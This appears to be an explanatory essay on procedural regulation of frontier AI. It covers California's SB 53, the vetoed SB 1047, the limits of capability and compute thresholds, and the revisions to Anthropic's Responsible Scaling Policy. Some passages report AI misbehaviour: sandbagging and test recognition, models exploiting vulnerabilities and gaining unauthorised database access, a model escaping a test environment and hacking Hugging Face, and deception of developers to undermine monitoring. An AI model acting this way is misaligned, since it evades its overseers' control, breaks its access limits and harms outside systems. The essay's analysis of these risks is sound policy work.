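# Mandatory risk assessment and disclosure by AI developers without fixed capability thresholds

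## Two ways to regulate a hazard: limits and procedures

A government that wants to control a dangerous activity can set a limit or require a procedure. Speed limits and maximum radiation doses for hospital staff are examples of limits. The authority decides in advance how much is too much, and anyone who exceeds that amount breaks the law. Under a procedural rule, the authority requires whoever runs the activity to study the hazard, write a plan for controlling it and, in many cases, publish the plan or file it with an official body. A company can comply fully with such a rule and still run a considerable risk, because the rule dictates the steps it must take but not the result.

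The first laws on the most capable AI systems, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, rely mainly on procedure. They apply to the largest developers of general-purpose models, such as the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude. These companies must assess the serious risks of their models, write down how they manage those risks, and publish or file the results. No law yet fixes a level of capability above which a company may not build or release a model.

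### Rules on technology, performance and management

Regulators in other fields used procedural rules long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a company's work into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage at which the government steps in. A technology-based rule applies to the acting stage and prescribes equipment or methods, such as a particular filter on a factory chimney. A performance-based rule applies to output. It might cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let the employer find the cheapest way to comply. Management-based regulation, the procedural type, applies to planning. The government requires the company to identify its own hazards and devise its own controls, within general criteria for what a plan must contain.

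Meat processing is one example. US inspectors had long checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, so in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to draw up hazard plans. Each plant must trace its process from the arrival of the food, identify the points where it can remove or reduce contamination, set its own limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the process when a reading falls outside the limit. Inspectors may examine the plan and records and can find the plant in violation, but the plant does not need their approval before it starts. The department also sets its own standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, so the regime combines a procedure with a few fixed limits.

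Coglianese and Lazer compare the three types of rule by what each costs the government to design and enforce. A performance rule works well where officials can measure the harm cheaply. Officials can find one good method and prescribe it where companies run similar operations with stable technology. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds and the company knows more than the regulator about what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

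Frontier AI, the usual term for the most capable current general-purpose models, meets most of this description. Developers change their methods from one model to the next, catastrophes are too rare to count, and the companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. The description fits less well in one respect, because only a handful of companies build such models, and a regulator with enough expert staff could in principle study each company closely.

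Relying on a company's superior knowledge is also the main weakness of the approach, since the company may have little reason to look hard for problems or to fix those it finds. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions, whether to plan and whether to carry out the plan. Before planning, the company knows the cost of planning, C, and the payoff it expects from carrying out the plan, E(M). After planning, it knows the actual payoff, M. Without penalties, it plans only if E(M) exceeds C, and carries out the plan only if M is positive. If E(M) is below C but M turns out positive, a duty to plan is enough, because the company will then carry out the plan in its own interest. Massachusetts relied on this reasoning in a law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan for using less, but not to follow the plan. If M is negative, carrying out the plan would cost the company money,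 so the government also needs a penalty for failing to do so. Coglianese and Lazer think the hardest case, in which companies lack sufficient reason either to plan or to act, is the most common.

Forcing companies to act on their findings can discourage them from investigating, as Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with an example. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal a way to gain $1 million. The company will do the study if it costs less than the expected gain of $100,000. Now suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the company to take at a cost of $2 million. The expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not doing the study. A company that has already done it has a reason to hide the result. Coglianese and Lazer therefore hold that a government that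 enforces plans must also require the planning, and must make it transparent enough for officials to evaluate the data behind it. An AI developer deciding how thoroughly to test a model is in a similar position if a bad result would oblige it to delay a release.

Disclosure can inform the public or make managers notice the harm their company causes. Coglianese and Lazer treat informing the public as a goal in itself, which a government might pursue with any type of rule. They count disclosure aimed at managers as an elementary form of management-based regulation. The AI laws serve both purposes. Their drafters also had to decide how detailed the required plans should be. More detailed criteria make it easier for inspectors to tell whether a company has complied, but they take away the flexibility that justified the approach.

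### Three meanings of "threshold"

Debates about AI law use the word "threshold" for three different things, which makes the phrase "no fixed threshold" easy to misread.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model becomes subject to a restriction or a stronger safeguard. AI companies have written several into their own safety policies. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Bommasani, Singer et al., *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025).

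A coverage threshold decides which companies a law applies to. California's current law, SB 53, bases its thresholds on the number of computing operations used to train a model (more than 10^26) and the company's annual revenue (more than $500 million for the heaviest duties). According to Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, these thresholds are meant to cover only systems that pose risks to society at large. Crossing them brings duties but does not prohibit anything. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to US banking, where a bank with $250 billion in assets comes under closer supervision. That figure is not treated as the point at which a bank becomes unsound. A coverage threshold can also use the results of capability tests, as long as a high score only brings the model within the law's scope.

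A risk tolerance is the probability and severity of harm that a decision-maker is prepared to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk threshold and gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two such figures. When a risk falls between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

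Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a rough proxy for risk. Risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society could defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest deriving capability thresholds from a risk tolerance. A company or regulator would decide how much harm is acceptable, trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too great.

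Developers mostly skip the first of these steps. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that company thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors that affect its likelihood. This makes it harder to justify assigning a given safeguard to a given level. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the tolerance, but AI laws so far contain no figure comparable to those in aviation or nuclear power.

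"No fixed threshold" here means only that the law sets no level of capability that counts as safe. The law may still define which companies it covers, and developers may set and revise their own capability thresholds.

### SB 1047, its veto and "trust but verify"

US policy took this form after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, submit them to the state attorney general, and keep the ability to switch off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). *SB 1047* would also have barred developers from releasing a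 covered model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

SB 1047 set no capability threshold either, but its ban on unreasonable risk was a limit on results. The ban amounted to a risk tolerance stated in words rather than numbers, which developers would have had to interpret themselves before each release.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he mainly criticised the coverage threshold. The bill selected models by the cost and computing power of their training, and he warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, regardless of whether it was deployed in a high-risk setting. He nonetheless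 agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols, enforceable consequences, and rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities are heading. Little in this reasoning counts against a ban on unreasonable risk as such, and SB 53 retains the use of training compute that he criticised.

Newsom then asked three experts to help the state find a workable approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published the final California Report in June. In it, Bommasani and colleagues endorse no particular bill but recommend an approach they call "trust but verify". The government would draw on companies' expertise, require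 them to publish information about their systems, and check what they say through outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

The "verify" half draws on the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a company's account of its own risks needs independent confirmation, though they do not suggest that AI companies share these motives. The tobacco case also shows how little a weak disclosure duty can reveal. The first US regulation of the industry, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking may be hazardous, which conveyed very little of what the companies knew.

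Bommasani and colleagues explain the need for better information with the "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific review of AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If policymakers act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie study of how to implement the California law, adds that premature rules can become entrenched.

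The history of the internet supports both sides of the dilemma. Its early protocols served a small, trusted community. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by 1976, yet in 1988 a program by a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The vulnerabilities persisted as the network became commercial. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a warning against delay. But delay did harm because early choices were hard to undo, and a badly designed early rule could be just as hard to remove.

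They propose starting with duties that produce evidence. A duty to assess and publish is a comparatively safe way to act early, since it contains no capability figure that could go out of date, and what companies disclose can inform stricter rules later. It does less to address the danger of waiting, because publication does not by itself reduce a grave risk that an assessment has revealed. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency does not guarantee accountability or redress. Addressing the danger of waiting has also become more urgent. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

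SB 53 was Senator Wiener's second attempt at AI safety legislation. In July 2025 he expanded the bill to follow the working group's recommendations, and his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), described it as turning the leading companies' voluntary commitments into law. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, and there are further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS sees signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

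## Why no capability limit has been fixed, and what decides who is covered

A legislature would find it difficult to choose a capability limit for these frameworks because capability is only one of several things that determine how much harm a model is likely to do.

### Why capability is a poor measure of risk

In a hypothetical case, ten groups a year attempt a mass-casualty attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year. A new model that helps with the technical work raises each group's chance to 0.3% and the expected number to 0.03. This adds 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years on average.

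The developer then installs safeguards that stop 90% of misuse, and the added risk falls to 0.002 successes a year, or one in 500 years. Later somebody steals the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and runs a copy without the safeguards, which returns the added risk to 0.02. The model's capability never changed, so a capability limit would have treated these situations the same. If more attackers made 50 attempts a year instead of ten, the unprotected model would add 0.1 successes a year.

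Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' safety policies cover the model itself more systematically than the tools it can use, who has access to it and how other companies build it into their products.

A regulator could try to solve this problem by deriving a capability limit from a risk tolerance, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest. Suppose it would accept 0.005 additional successful attacks a year. With ten attempts a year and no safeguards, a model would be allowed to raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points, because 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005. With safeguards that stop 90% of misuse, the limit would be 0.5 points. The model in the example adds 0.2 points, so it would pass with its safeguards and fail without them. A statute could set such a limit, but it would also have to specify the safeguards, and officials would have to revise the figure whenever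 the number of attackers or the quality of security changed.

They would also need real numbers to replace the invented ones. Rare and severe events have little or no history, so analysts have to rely on expert judgement. Databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which tend to cover the events that attract attention, not necessarily the most likely or the worst. Researchers have begun to break attacks into steps and estimate how much AI helps with each one. Ziosi and colleagues cite nine such models for cyberattacks, but they describe the field as far behind risk modelling in other safety-critical industries.

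### What tests can and cannot establish

A fixed limit would need a more straightforward measure of capability than current tests provide, and a low test score does not prove that a model is safe. A developer may test a model with less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will later have, and so underestimate what the model can do. Small differences in the wording of a prompt can also change the score. Ziosi and colleagues add that most tests examine a model in isolation, although real tasks often involve vague goals, other software and other people.

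A high score can be just as inconclusive. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. Anthropic (2026) concluded that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests alone were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to gather better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

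Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Such a model might behave more cautiously than in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This is a problem for any limit that depends on a test result, because models are likely to get better at recognising and manipulating tests as they gain the capabilities that the limit is meant to control.

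### Marginal risk and the missing tolerance

Developers often avoid the question of total risk by estimating marginal risk, which is how much a model changes risk compared with some baseline. European transport regulators do something similar when they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. AI developers, however, do not share a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

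The choice of baseline can decide the result. In the example above, the unprotected model adds 0.02 successes a year compared with a world without it. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, it adds almost nothing, so two companies could cite each other's models to justify their own. If the developer reached the same level through five releases, each might add only 0.004 to the one before, and no single release would look alarming. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk across the industry could climb unnoticed in this way.

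The comparison still has some merit, because a company that withholds its model does not prevent harm that attackers could cause with another company's. The argument is weaker when a government makes it, since a government can hold every developer under its jurisdiction to the same standard.

Without a legal tolerance for total risk, AI developers set their own criteria and apply them differently. Even if they agreed on a figure for each type of harm, they would have to decide how to combine the figures. A model's risks of biological attack and cyberattack could each be tolerable, but their total intolerable. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks mostly omit this step or leave it implicit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in testing and safeguards that fail, but the frameworks often lack one.

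### Anthropic's retreat from conditional commitments

Anthropic based its safety policy on capability thresholds for more than two years before it changed course, and its experience is the best documented test of this approach. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company committed to applying a certain set of safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for instance, included software filters meant mainly to stop people with fairly modest skills and resources from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, expecting to fill in the details as models improved.

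Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. It kept the capability thresholds but attached two lists of measures to them: what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors, and what it thought the whole industry should do. The two lists can differ widely. One threshold concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises protections against this threat that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover a wider range of uses. For the industry, it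 recommends a "strong argument" that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means protection against theft by states.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company grades itself against but does not treat as binding. In February, for example, it set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, ahead of a January 2027 target. Anthropic publishes the other document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. It assesses the overall risk from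 the company's models, including some that only its own staff use, and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case. Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards required at higher levels. RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

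Anthropic also argues that it faces a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and the company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. This is a familiar argument for regulation, and it also serves the interests of a company that wants to keep releasing products.

Another reason is that a fixed threshold can discourage a company from declaring that it has crossed it, much as the company in Coglianese and Lazer's example avoids a study because the regulator would make it act on the findings. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to make the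 declaration. A company can describe its risks more candidly when doing so has less serious consequences for it, but the description then also restrains it less.

### The debate over the change

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to maintain commitments it will not follow. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place, and that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also value that version 3.0 covers internal models, which can be dangerous before any public release.

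However, they think that without the implied promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Deploying without adequate safeguards would previously have drawn heavy public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. They doubt the same would happen if Anthropic published a report that described the risk as unacceptable but still justified deployment. Other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, might weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. Its policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only under narrow conditions.

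Other critics, as Williams and Freund report, say that Anthropic made the old commitment look more binding than it was. A footnote had always allowed an exception, at first only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This supports the critics' complaint, but it also means that the company gave up less in 2026 than the headlines suggested, since the change only spared it the embarrassment of invoking an exception it already had.

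Version 2 of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Defenders can say that nobody could measure the old threshold properly, while sceptics can say that the company moved it as its models came close, and the facts fit both accounts. The ability to revise a threshold at will is a weakness of any voluntary policy.

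Anthropic has revised the policy several more times. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment, but only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it applies when a delay would do the company the least harm.

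Williams and Freund argued in March that Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation, and it has since done so. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. That would be a limit on results, but on the pace of progress rather than the capability of a given model.

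### A threshold crossed without a model that crosses it

The remaining threshold for automated research soon showed how hard such thresholds are to apply. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate of progress is more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress.

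METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the company's August assessment with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR said she thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

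Anthropic reached a similar conclusion within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A document dated 9 November, which accompanied its newest released model, stated with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

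Under version 3.4, Anthropic's planned measures at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports. Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. If a statute used the same wording as a prohibition, a court would have to decide whether progress had doubled, what rate to expect without automation, and how much of the difference to attribute to AI.

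### The case for keeping thresholds

Capability thresholds can still be useful. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want companies to rely mainly on them for individual decisions, because estimates of risk are not yet reliable enough. Testing a model's abilities is difficult, but easier than estimating how many people will try to misuse them and how many will succeed.

Thresholds have also changed what companies do. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards, and reports that it put ASL-3 into practice in May 2025 at reasonable cost. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar safety frameworks. These companies attach different consequences to their thresholds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta has treated reaching a threshold as a possible reason to withhold a model or stop development. OpenAI has used thresholds to trigger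 specific safeguards as capabilities rise.

A published threshold also gives developers some notice. ARI (2026), a US policy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. A developer in that position does not know where the limit lies, and would learn more from even an imprecise written threshold.

These arguments are stronger for thresholds that trigger further work than for thresholds that prohibit a model. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, and a mistake would have meant some unnecessary expense and inconvenience. Mistakes in either direction are more serious under a prohibition. Lawmakers must also decide who has the burden of proof. Ambiguous test results would favour release if regulators had to prove that a model is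 too capable, but could block nearly every new model if developers had to prove that it is not.

### Coverage by computing power

Lawmakers avoided that choice but still had to decide which companies must carry out the assessments. The US state laws start from the amount of computing used in training, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists and measure it without interpreting test results. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold of 10^26. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

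Engineers estimate training compute with the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) the model trains on. The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter.

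Consider a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 4 × 10^13 tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is just under the state threshold and almost ten times the EU threshold. If the developer then uses 5 × 10^24 operations for further training, for instance to improve the model's reasoning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26. California counts this later training, so the model crosses the state threshold. The added computing is only about 5% of the original amount, and it counts the same whatever the model learned from it.

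An outsider could not reliably tell which side this model falls on, because the formula is an approximation and few developers publish the figures it needs. The formula also requires care with models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with ten times as many parameters that activates a tenth of them at a time needs about as much computation as the one above.

The larger problem is that compute tracks capability poorly, both over time and between models. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency tripled every year, a rate that Anthropic uses to illustrate a definition in its policy, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those lawmakers meant to cover. Cheaper chips would also let more developers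 cross the threshold, some of them with models that looked ordinary by then.

Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). A model with 2 × 10^10 parameters trained on 10^13 tokens of such data would need only 1.2 × 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds, yet it could gain some of the larger model's most useful abilities. The EU partly addresses this by counting the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Neither threshold counts the computing a model uses after training, when extra time to reason or better tools can make it considerably more capable. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, applies here.

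Companies may also exploit definitions and thresholds to reduce their regulatory burden, as Ziosi and colleagues warn. A developer close to 10^26 might stop a training run early or make up the difference with methods the law does not count. This would make little sense for the largest companies, which need bigger models to compete, but it is more plausible for a company that would otherwise fall just inside the law.

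### Revenue, spending and the company as a whole

A revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, and companies with large revenue often have many users, but revenue is a weak indicator of hazard. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors, trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and not yet sold anything would be a frontier developer under the state laws, but it would escape the heaviest duties until its revenue grew. Its model could still be stolen or cause harm inside the company.

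Some federal proposals therefore add a spending test. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's framework for Congress would cover models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The spending test would catch the laboratory in the example if it spent its money quickly enough. Counting only AI-related revenue would keep a large retailer from meeting the revenue test through its other sales. For both tests, accountants would have to decide how much of a cloud company's income or a chip designer's research budget relates to AI.

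Anthropic's proposal still depends on a model exceeding a compute threshold. Entity-based coverage would go further and apply the duties to the company itself, based, for example, on its total spending on AI research. A covered company would have to assess all its relevant activities, regardless of the size of any one training run. In the 6ND example, the extra 5% of training would no longer affect whether the duties apply.

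This would suit several risks that are not tied to a single model. Security against theft depends on the company's computers and staff, and in the invented example it changes the risk tenfold. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about public releases. Anthropic's November announcement is another example, because the company judged that its research programme had crossed a threshold that its newest released model had not.

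A law that covers companies according to their spending may miss a small team that distils a powerful model or removes the safeguards from one whose weights are public. Legislators could lower the spending threshold, but that would burden many companies that pose no comparable risk. Alternatively, they could cover the largest companies and let officials designate others, much as the EU allows for individual models. Officials would then have to judge which smaller developers are dangerous enough to include, using much the same uncertain evidence about capability that made a fixed limit unattractive.

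## What the AI laws require developers to assess and publish

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Suppose a developer had $3 billion in revenue last year and has begun a training run that will take 3 × 10^26 operations. Both figures are above the act's coverage thresholds, so the company is a large frontier developer and bears every duty in the act. The text of the statute is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53* (2025).

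### From framework to release in California

The company must first write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The act covers a developer once it starts a large enough training run, so this duty can begin long before it has a model to release.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Four are the core of risk management: the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies in response to its assessments, its review of those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and its handling of the risks from in-house use. Those risks include a model getting around the company's oversight. The other six subjects are outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to safety incidents,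 internal governance, the adoption of national, international and industry standards, and updates to the framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The assessments cover catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from separate incidents can't be added together to meet the thresholds, and a fall in share prices doesn't count as property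 damage.

The definition also excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer may therefore discount what an attacker could find in a textbook, but not what the attacker could get only from a rival's model. On this point, the act settles the dispute over baselines for marginal risk.

The company must publish a transparency report no later than the model's release. Every frontier developer must list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all of this in a longer document, such as the system card that many developers already publish with a new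 model. No official has to approve the report and there is no waiting period, so the public may first learn of a risk on the day the model is released.

Under the act, releasing a model means making it available to a third party, so a company that only lets its own staff use a model does not have to publish a transparency report for it. It must instead send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and reports to the office. Developers submit them confidentially through an online portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the act exempts them from the state's public records law. The public can therefore learn the company's general approach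 to internal use from its framework, but cannot see the findings of its assessments.

The same portal takes reports of critical safety incidents, from companies and from members of the public. The company has 15 days from the time it discovers an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

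- someone gains access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last kind can occur before anyone comes to harm. If thieves copied the example company's weights but had not yet used them, the company would have no duty to report the theft, even though a warning would be most useful then. It may also have no duty to report a model that breaks out of a test environment and into another company's computers, unless the model also deceived its developer. OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to close part of this gap, after admitting that one of its models had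 escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring for such incidents while models are in training or evaluation.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

The company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. The act does not require the company to get approval for a redaction or to give the state the full text. An official who doubted that a passage was a trade secret would need another legal means of obtaining it.

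SB 53 also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive's sincere but careless assurance could still break the law.

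The ban also covers statements outside official filings. In the online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language summary from 2025, one commenter argued that this gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk, since silence in an interview or a blog post carries no legal danger. Another participant, tlevin, replied that companies cannot stay silent altogether because the act requires them to publish a framework and summaries of their assessments. Both points seem right. The act guarantees a minimum of formal disclosure but makes candour slightly riskier in informal settings, where executives and researchers have often been most open about their worries.

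A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and an equally powerful model must still publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

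Employees are another source of information for the state. The act protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Employees outside these roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

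### What the developer decides for itself

An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". The framework duty is less demanding than its ten subjects suggest, because a developer must describe its approach to each one, but the act does not define an adequate approach. This is clearest for thresholds, since developers can set very different ones and still meet the requirement to define them. One might apply stronger safeguards when its model gives any measurable help to a trained biologist, while another might wait until the model can guide a beginner through every step of making a weapon.

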